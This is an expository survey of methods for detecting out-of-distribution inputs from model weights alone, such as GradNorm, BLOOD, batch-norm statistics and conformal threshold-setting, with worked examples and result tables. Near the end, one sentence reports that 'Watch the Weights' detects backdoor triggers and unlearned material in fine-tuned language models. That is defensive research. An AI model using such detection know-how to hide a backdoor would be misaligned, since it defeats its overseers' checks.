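People who download a finished model often have neither a trusted set nor any of its training data. Begon and Geurts (2021), in *Sample-free white-box out-of-distribution detection for deep learning*, list several reasons. The data may be private, as with medical records, or too large to distribute. Companies may not want to help their competitors, and some developers lose the data. The user still has the weights, which training shaped to fit the normal data, so they might contain enough information to recognise an unfamiliar input.

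### Black-box, white-box and open-box methods

*Out-of-Distribution Detection by Leveraging Between-Layer Transformation Smoothness* (Jelenić, Jukić and colleagues, 2023) sorts detectors by what a user must have to run them. A black-box method needs only the model's outputs. A white-box method also needs the weights and the architecture. An open-box method needs more than the model itself, such as training data, abnormal examples or control over the training. Mahalanobis distance, nearest neighbours and Outlier Exposure are all open-box. The paper points out that researchers often compare methods from different groups as if they were equally easy to use.

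The simplest black-box score is the top-answer probability. It has the same weakness as MCM, the detector that compares an image with class names, because it depends only on the differences between the logits, the raw numbers that the classifier computes for each class. Suppose a food classifier gives a bowl of soup logits of 9, 3 and 2 for soup, pizza and salad, and gives an empty bowl 5, −1 and −2. The top-answer probability is 99.7% for both. The energy score keeps the information that this probability discards:

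E(x) = −log(the sum of e^(z_c) over all classes),

where z_c is the logit for class c. It is about −9 for the soup and −5 for the empty bowl, so the bowl looks more abnormal. Jelenić and colleagues count energy as a black-box method, but a service that returns only probabilities doesn't reveal enough to compute it.

### GradNorm

Huang, Geng and Li (2021), in *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild*, use the weights too. Their score, GradNorm, measures how strongly the weights would have to change to make the classifier spread its probability evenly over all C classes. For the last layer, the calculation is short. Let h_i be the i-th number in the embedding and p_j the probability of class j. The gradient for the weight that connects them is h_i × (p_j − 1/C), and adding up the absolute values over all these weights gives

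GradNorm(x) = (the sum of |h_i|) × (the sum of |p_j − 1/C|).

The first factor is the size of the embedding, and the second measures the classifier's confidence. Both tend to be larger for normal images, so a low score suggests that an image is abnormal.

Suppose there are four classes. A normal image has an embedding of size 50 and probabilities of 97%, 1%, 1% and 1%, so its score is 50 × 1.44 = 72. An abnormal image has an embedding of size 40 and probabilities of 40%, 20%, 20% and 20%, so its score is 40 × 0.3 = 12.

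A detector could instead measure how much the weights would have to change to make the classifier fully certain of its top answer. The second factor is then 2 × (1 − the top probability). The normal image now scores 50 × 0.06 = 3 and the abnormal image 40 × 1.2 = 48, so the abnormal image has the larger gradient. This version works much less well than GradNorm. On one collection of scenes, it accepted 48 percentage points more abnormal images. A possible reason, judging by the formula, is that the larger embeddings of normal images now raise a score that should be low for them.

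Huang and colleagues compared five scores on an ImageNet classifier, averaging over photographs of plants and animals, two collections of scenes, and textures:

| Score | AUROC | Abnormal images accepted when 95% of normal ones are |
|---|---|---|
| Top-answer probability | 79.3% | 77.0% |
| ODIN | 82.6% | 73.0% |
| Energy | 82.7% | 71.0% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 62.0% | 81.7% |
| GradNorm | 86.3% | 54.7% |

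GradNorm did best without any stored images, although its lead over energy shrank to less than one percentage point of AUROC on another type of network. Its AUROC also fell from 84.6% to 78.9% when the network was three times as wide. Huang and colleagues chose the last layer partly by testing different layers and ways of adding up the gradients on the same four abnormal collections, but a user who copies their settings needs no abnormal data.

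### Statistics stored inside the network

Begon and Geurts follow a stricter rule and use no normal or abnormal images, even for tuning. Several of their scores use the last layer, which stores one weight vector for each class. One such score is the angle between an image's embedding and the predicted class's weight vector. This angle should be small for normal images.

Another group of scores uses batch normalisation, a step in many image networks that rescales the values in each channel using a stored mean and standard deviation. These are estimated from the training images, so the network's weights include a rough summary of its reference data. Suppose a channel has a stored mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and a new image gives it an average value of 3.5. The image is (3.5 − 2)/0.5 = 3 standard deviations from the mean, which contributes 3² = 9 to the score. The score averages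 these squares over all channels.

Begon and Geurts also added most of their scores together. The scores have very different ranges, so they first had to be rescaled, which would usually require their means and spreads on normal images. Begon and Geurts measured these on images of random noise instead. The table gives the AUROC for a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10. The last row, included only for comparison, shows a classifier trained on both normal images and the same kind of abnormal images as in the test.

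| Score | Random noise | House numbers | Tiny ImageNet | LSUN scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-answer probability | 89.3% | 91.9% | 87.1% | 90.1% |
| Angle to the class weights | 91.8% | 93.4% | 88.4% | 92.0% |
| Distance from the stored means | 100.0% | 80.3% | 34.2% | 22.7% |
| Sum of the scores | 97.8% | 97.8% | 88.9% | 91.6% |
| Trained on abnormal images | 100.0% | 99.8% | 90.8% | 96.1% |

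The stored means detect noise perfectly but are misleading for ordinary photographs, where abnormal images lie closer to the means than normal ones do. Summarizing each channel separately can reveal a gross difference in the pixels, but evidently captures little about which objects are in the picture. The sum is more dependable than its individual terms, and on Tiny ImageNet it comes within two percentage points of the classifier trained on abnormal images.

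### How BLOOD works

Lower layers of a language model tend to represent features such as word forms and grammar, while upper layers represent meaning and the task. Jelenić and colleagues hypothesize that training makes the steps from one layer to the next smooth for familiar inputs but leaves them rougher for unfamiliar ones. A step is smooth at a given input if a small change to the vector at one layer produces only a small change at the next.

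The Jacobian matrix J records these effects. Its entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the i-th number in the next layer changes with the j-th number in the current layer. The BLOOD method adds up the squares of all the entries, which gives the squared Frobenius norm ‖J‖². A high value means the step between layers is rough, so the input is probably abnormal.

Computing the whole matrix takes one pass for every column, which is slow when a layer has hundreds of numbers. BLOOD therefore estimates the total:

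1. Draw a random vector v, and compute Jv. This shows how the next layer changes when the current vector moves slightly in the direction v.
2. Draw a second random vector w, multiply it entry by entry with Jv, add up the products and square the result. This gives (wᵀJv)².
3. Repeat with 50 pairs of random vectors, and average the results.

The estimate is correct on average if the entries of v and w are independent, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Take the matrix

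J = [1 2; 0 1],

with rows (1, 2) and (0, 1). The exact answer is 1² + 2² + 0² + 1² = 6. Suppose every entry of v and w is either 1 or −1, with equal probability. Reversing all the signs in a vector doesn't affect the square, so there are only four cases to check:

| v | Jv | w | wᵀJv | Square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (3, 1) | (1, 1) | 4 | 16 |
| (1, 1) | (3, 1) | (1, −1) | 2 | 4 |
| (1, −1) | (−1, −1) | (1, 1) | −2 | 4 |
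| (1, −1) | (−1, −1) | (1, −1) | 0 | 0 |

The average is (16 + 4 + 4 + 0)/4 = 6, as it should be. A single pair could have given anything from 0 to 16, which is why BLOOD averages over 50. (The second vector isn't strictly necessary. The squared length of Jv is 10 in the first two rows and 2 in the others, which also averages 6 and varies less.)

Jelenić and colleagues tested two versions. One averages the score over all the steps between layers, and the other uses only the last step, where they expected the difference between familiar and unfamiliar inputs to be largest.

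### BLOOD against Mahalanobis distance

The tests used two language models, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, each fine-tuned on eight text-classification datasets, for a total of 16 model-dataset pairs. The abnormal texts came from the One Billion Word Benchmark, a large, varied collection of sentences. The table gives the AUROC of BLOOD's last-step version, energy and Mahalanobis distance. Of the three, only Mahalanobis distance uses the training data.

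| Normal text | RoBERTa: BLOOD | Energy | Mahalanobis | ELECTRA: BLOOD | Energy | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 72.8% | 71.6% | 85.4% | 78.1% | 72.0% | 78.9% |
| Subjective and objective sentences | 74.7% | 75.8% | 93.5% | 77.4% | 70.5% | 81.6% |
| News | 62.0% | 76.4% | 82.6% | 80.3% | 79.8% | 86.1% |
| Questions | 95.3% | 96.3% | 96.7% | 98.9% | 97.5% | 97.5% |
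| Patents | 89.5% | 85.8% | 97.4% | 96.7% | 84.6% | 98.3% |
| Amazon reviews | 93.2% | 92.4% | 98.4% | 91.7% | 90.6% | 95.5% |
| Film genres | 85.2% | 86.5% | 95.1% | 90.6% | 80.4% | 93.0% |
| Newsgroup posts | 72.0% | 82.7% | 90.7% | 82.5% | 80.8% | 89.1% |

Mahalanobis distance beat BLOOD on 15 of the 16 pairs, and the exception was ELECTRA on questions. Mahalanobis distance averaged 91.2% and BLOOD 83.8%. Users who have the training data therefore have little reason to choose BLOOD for inputs like these.

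For users who have only the model's weights, the better choice between BLOOD and energy depends on the model. BLOOD beat energy on all eight datasets with ELECTRA but on only three with RoBERTa, where energy had the higher average. Jelenić and colleagues attribute this to how fine-tuning changed each model. It changed ELECTRA's last layer most, so the last step between layers became much smoother for normal text. On the simpler datasets, both models' internal vectors usually changed more for normal texts than for abnormal ones. On the four more complex datasets, RoBERTa's vectors changed about as much for abnormal texts as for normal ones, and the steps for abnormal texts became rougher, which also helps BLOOD.

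One experiment tested the effect of complexity by reducing the patent dataset to two classes. BLOOD's AUROC fell from 89.5% to 79.7% with RoBERTa and from 96.7% to 71.7% with ELECTRA. The AUROC of the top-answer probability rose from 70.2% to 89.7% with RoBERTa and from 78.6% to 93.2% with ELECTRA. BLOOD may thus be a poor choice for a model with an easy task, where the top-answer probability works well.

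Near-OOD text was harder for every method to detect. A test of semantic shift treated half the newsgroups as normal and the other half as abnormal. A test of background shift treated film reviews as normal and Yelp reviews of restaurants and other businesses as abnormal. The task for both sets of reviews was to tell positive ones from negative ones.

| Shift | Model | BLOOD | Top-answer probability | Mahalanobis |
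|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic | RoBERTa | 61.6% | 69.5% | 72.0% |
| Semantic | ELECTRA | 62.5% | 63.2% | 64.2% |
| Background | RoBERTa | 62.7% | 54.3% | 59.4% |
| Background | ELECTRA | 59.4% | 43.0% | 39.3% |

BLOOD was the best method for background shift, but its 63% is still a weak result. Users may not want a detector to reject Yelp reviews, since the classifiers were more accurate on them than on the film reviews they were trained on. This is possibly because Yelp reviews are longer and contain more clues.

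### Nudging the input

A post on the forum LessWrong, *how 2 tell if ur input is out of distribution given only model weights*, proposes an even simpler method. It records a vector from the middle of the model before and after a small change to the input, then computes the cosine similarity of the two vectors. The post predicts that the similarity will fall more for familiar inputs.

The reasoning is that a model has to discard information. A classifier that separates trucks from lizards doesn't need most of the other differences between pictures, so those differences have little effect on its internal representation. Unfamiliar inputs should therefore fall in "pinched" regions, where a small change to the input hardly changes the representation. Training would have expanded the regions that contain familiar inputs, so a small change there should have a larger effect.

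The evidence consists of four images, some ordinary photographs and some photographs the author had scribbled on with a drawing program. One commenter noted that the difference between the first two was small and that four images are too few to judge by. The author says someone also replicated the method in language models, but the post gives no figures.

The same commenter raised the more basic objection that a model might respond strongly to changes in some parts of the normal data and weakly in others, so a weak response would not show that an input is unfamiliar. The author replied by repeating the argument about discarded information. That argument explains why the average response might differ between familiar and unfamiliar inputs, but not why the two groups wouldn't overlap, and four images are too few to show how much they do.

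Other commenters pointed to existing research. The author answered that the six papers on one commenter's list either required a dataset or relied on classifiers being less confident about unfamiliar inputs. This is a fair complaint about those six, but the list did not include BLOOD or the work of Begon and Geurts. Someone in the thread also suggested training an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs its input, and measuring how badly it reconstructs a new image. That would require the training set, which the author's method is meant to do without. The method also works on any part of a model and doesn't require labels or a loss function.

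### Whether the two methods expect opposite signs

BLOOD treats a strong response to a small change as a sign of an abnormal input, while the post treats it as a sign of a normal one. Both could be right, because they measure different things.

Cosine similarity depends on both the vector's length and how far it moves. Suppose a nudge moves a familiar input's vector sideways by 0.5 and an unfamiliar one's by 1. If the familiar vector has length 2 and the unfamiliar one length 10, their cosine similarities fall to 0.970 and 0.995. The unfamiliar vector has moved further, as BLOOD would predict, but its direction has changed less, as the post would predict. This requires familiar inputs to have shorter vectors, but Sun and colleagues found the opposite in image classifiers, for the embeddings used by their nearest-neighbour detector.

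The two methods also measure different parts of the model. BLOOD's better version measures only the last step between layers, and the post measures everything from the input to a middle layer. Suppose the early layers multiply a small change by 4 for familiar inputs and the last step multiplies it by 0.5, while both factors are 1 for unfamiliar inputs. Both methods would again work, because the last step is smoother for familiar inputs and the middle layer responds to them four times as strongly. But the version of BLOOD that averages over all the steps would fail. In the experiments, that version did better than chance on all 16 pairs, though only just on two of them, so large early responses to familiar inputs were probably not typical of those text models. The post used an image model, which may differ.

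Most related work on images finds an effect in the same direction as BLOOD's. *AdaSCALE* (2025) found that, in a ResNet-50, the strongest activations shift more under small changes when the image is abnormal. In *Leveraging Perturbation Robustness to Enhance Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Chen, Yeh and colleagues (2025) changed images slightly to lower the classifier's confidence, which fell more for abnormal images. When a CIFAR-10 detector used the lowest confidence reached, it accepted 38% of CIFAR-100 images instead of 53%, at a threshold that accepted 95% of normal images.

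*Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Park, Jung and colleagues, 2026) measures sensitivity to changes in the weights instead of the input. It uses the curvature of the loss, or how sharply a model's error rises as its weights change. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, the largest curvature averaged 203 on normal images, 1,228 on near-OOD images and 3,417 on far-OOD images.

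ODIN provides some evidence for the other sign. It nudges an image to raise the classifier's confidence, on the assumption that confidence will rise more for normal images. Chen and colleagues report that it often raises confidence in near-OOD images instead, since confidence in normal images is already high. In their test on CIFAR-100 images, ODIN's AUROC was 82.2%, compared with 87.2% for the plain top-answer probability. GradNorm also relies on normal inputs producing a larger response, but choosing a different target reverses this.

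The post's sign is therefore possible but has less support, and none of these studies measured the same cosine similarity. Running the method on a standard benchmark would show which sign is right for a given model. Without data, a user has to guess the sign, and a wrong guess turns an AUROC of 80% into 20%. A user with some normal examples could instead flag responses that are unusually strong or unusually weak, as the typical-set test does for likelihood.

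An AUROC below 50% can also come from mislabeled test data rather than a wrong sign. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) tested a detector that switches off parts of a model and measures how the embedding responds. The detector had an AUROC of 32.6% on one set of documents, where the "abnormal" class, memos, turned out to be in the training data and was correctly treated as familiar. After Balachandran removed the memos and retrained the model, the AUROC rose to 91.1%. Mahalanobis distance on the ordinary embeddings reached 93.7%, and measuring the response to switching off parts of the model gave no meaningful improvement over it across 19 corrected tests.

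Some methods of this kind also need more than the weights. *DUO* (Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic, 2026) combines a diffusion model's reconstruction error with the sensitivity of its internal features to small perturbations. The paper describes the method as unsupervised and training-free, but it requires a diffusion model trained on the normal data and a separate set of normal images to choose the layer and noise levels and to combine the two scores.

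### From unfamiliar inputs to wrong answers

A language model chooses each token from a fixed vocabulary, so each choice resembles classification with very many classes. *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Pourreza and colleagues, 2026) uses this similarity to adapt two OOD scores to finding incorrect answers.

One score measures how close the model is to choosing another token. For each rival token, it divides the difference between the chosen token's logit and the rival's by the distance between their weight vectors. If the logits are 9 and 6 and the weight vectors are 2 apart, the embedding is 3/2 = 1.5 units from the boundary where the two logits are equal. The score averages this distance over the rivals, divides it by the embedding's distance from the mean of the training embeddings, and averages the result over the answer. A low score suggests a wrong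 answer. The other score subtracts the same mean from the embedding and measures how well the result lines up with the chosen token's weight vector.

For most language models, only the developer can compute that mean. Liu and colleagues replace it with the point where the model comes closest to giving every token the same logit, which they calculate from the weights. For the small Llama model in their main tests, this point is zero, so nothing is subtracted. With the second score, the replacement worked better than a mean computed from the benchmark's own training questions. On commonsense questions, the AUROC was 66.1% with the replacement and 62.8% with the computed mean.

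The boundary score reached 68.2% on the same questions and 75.6% on maths word problems, compared with 63.2% and 69.6% for perplexity. Using sample questions to choose the number of rival tokens raised the boundary score's results only slightly, to 69.2% and 76.4%. The score therefore hardly needs data, although the prompts did include a few worked examples to show the model how to answer.

Like the top-answer probability, these scores measure the model's uncertainty, not whether a question is out of distribution. Users may care more about wrong answers, but using OOD scores to predict them doesn't solve the original problem of detecting out-of-distribution questions.

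Another approach uses a second set of weights as the reference, as the likelihood ratio between a fine-tuned model and its base model does. *Watch the Weights* (2025) looks for behaviour that fine-tuning introduced, without using the fine-tuning data. It detected every use of a backdoor and 91% of questions about material that developers had trained a model to forget, with few false alarms. Measuring the false-alarm rate still requires normal inputs.

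### Why the threshold needs normal examples

None of these scores comes with a threshold. In Begon and Geurts's test of a CIFAR-10 classifier, the middle half of the summed scores ran from −153 to −123 for normal images and from −121 to −79 for images from Tiny ImageNet. A threshold of −122 would work fairly well, but a user couldn't find that number from the weights alone. Choosing a threshold is hard even when the score is a probability. A user might reasonably flag images whose top-answer probability is below 50%, but this would accept more than three-quarters of the Tiny ImageNet images.

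AUROC doesn't reveal this problem because it requires no threshold. Begon and Geurts chose it partly because their rule left them no normal images for setting one. FPR95 requires a threshold, but researchers set it using the normal images in the test set, which a user without data doesn't have.

A simple argument shows how many normal examples a guarantee requires. Suppose a user scores n normal inputs and then receives one more from the same source. Before anyone looks at the scores, each of the n + 1 inputs is equally likely to have the highest (ignoring ties). If the threshold is the highest of the first n scores, the probability of a false alarm is therefore

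1/(n + 1).

With 19 examples this is 1/20, or 5%. With 18 it is 5.3%, so a detector with 18 examples can guarantee 5% for every possible distribution of scores only by flagging nothing. A guarantee of 0.1% takes 999 examples. This is the rank argument behind conformal prediction, a general method for attaching guarantees to a model's outputs. The argument works for any score, however poor, because it concerns only false alarms, not how many abnormal inputs the detector catches.

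The guarantee is an average over all the samples the user might have drawn. With a particular set of 19 examples, there is a 38% chance (0.95¹⁹) that the true false-alarm rate is above 5%. Being 95% sure that it isn't takes more examples:

| False-alarm rate | Examples needed on average | Examples needed to be 95% sure |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 59 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 |

A larger sample also makes the threshold less dependent on a single extreme score. With 199 examples, the user can set the threshold at the tenth-highest score and still have an average false-alarm rate of 10/200 = 5%.

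These examples should come from the user's own normal inputs. They don't need class labels, and they don't have to come from the model's training data. A hospital that downloads a model trained on scans from another hospital's machine may find that all its own scans score somewhat high. A threshold set on the training data would then cause frequent false alarms, while one set on the hospital's own scans would keep false alarms at the chosen rate. This second threshold might also miss more abnormal scans, if they score no higher than the hospital's normal ones.

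Begon and Geurts recommend collecting a few inputs once the model is in use and having a person mark them as normal or abnormal. If nobody can do this, they suggest guessing what share of inputs is abnormal and flagging that share. Guessing too high causes false alarms. If 1% of inputs are abnormal and the user flags 5%, at least four in five alarms are false.

A user who has normal examples for setting the threshold can also use them to compute a distance score. The comparison between BLOOD and Mahalanobis distance gave Mahalanobis distance a full training set, so we can infer little from it about a user with 59 examples. Mahalanobis distance would probably do badly with so few, but cosine distance worked well on chatbot queries with only five stored examples per intent. A user could store half the examples and use the rest to set the threshold. Comparing that detector with BLOOD or GradNorm,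 with the same small sample for each, would be a fairer test of how much reference data the weights can replace.
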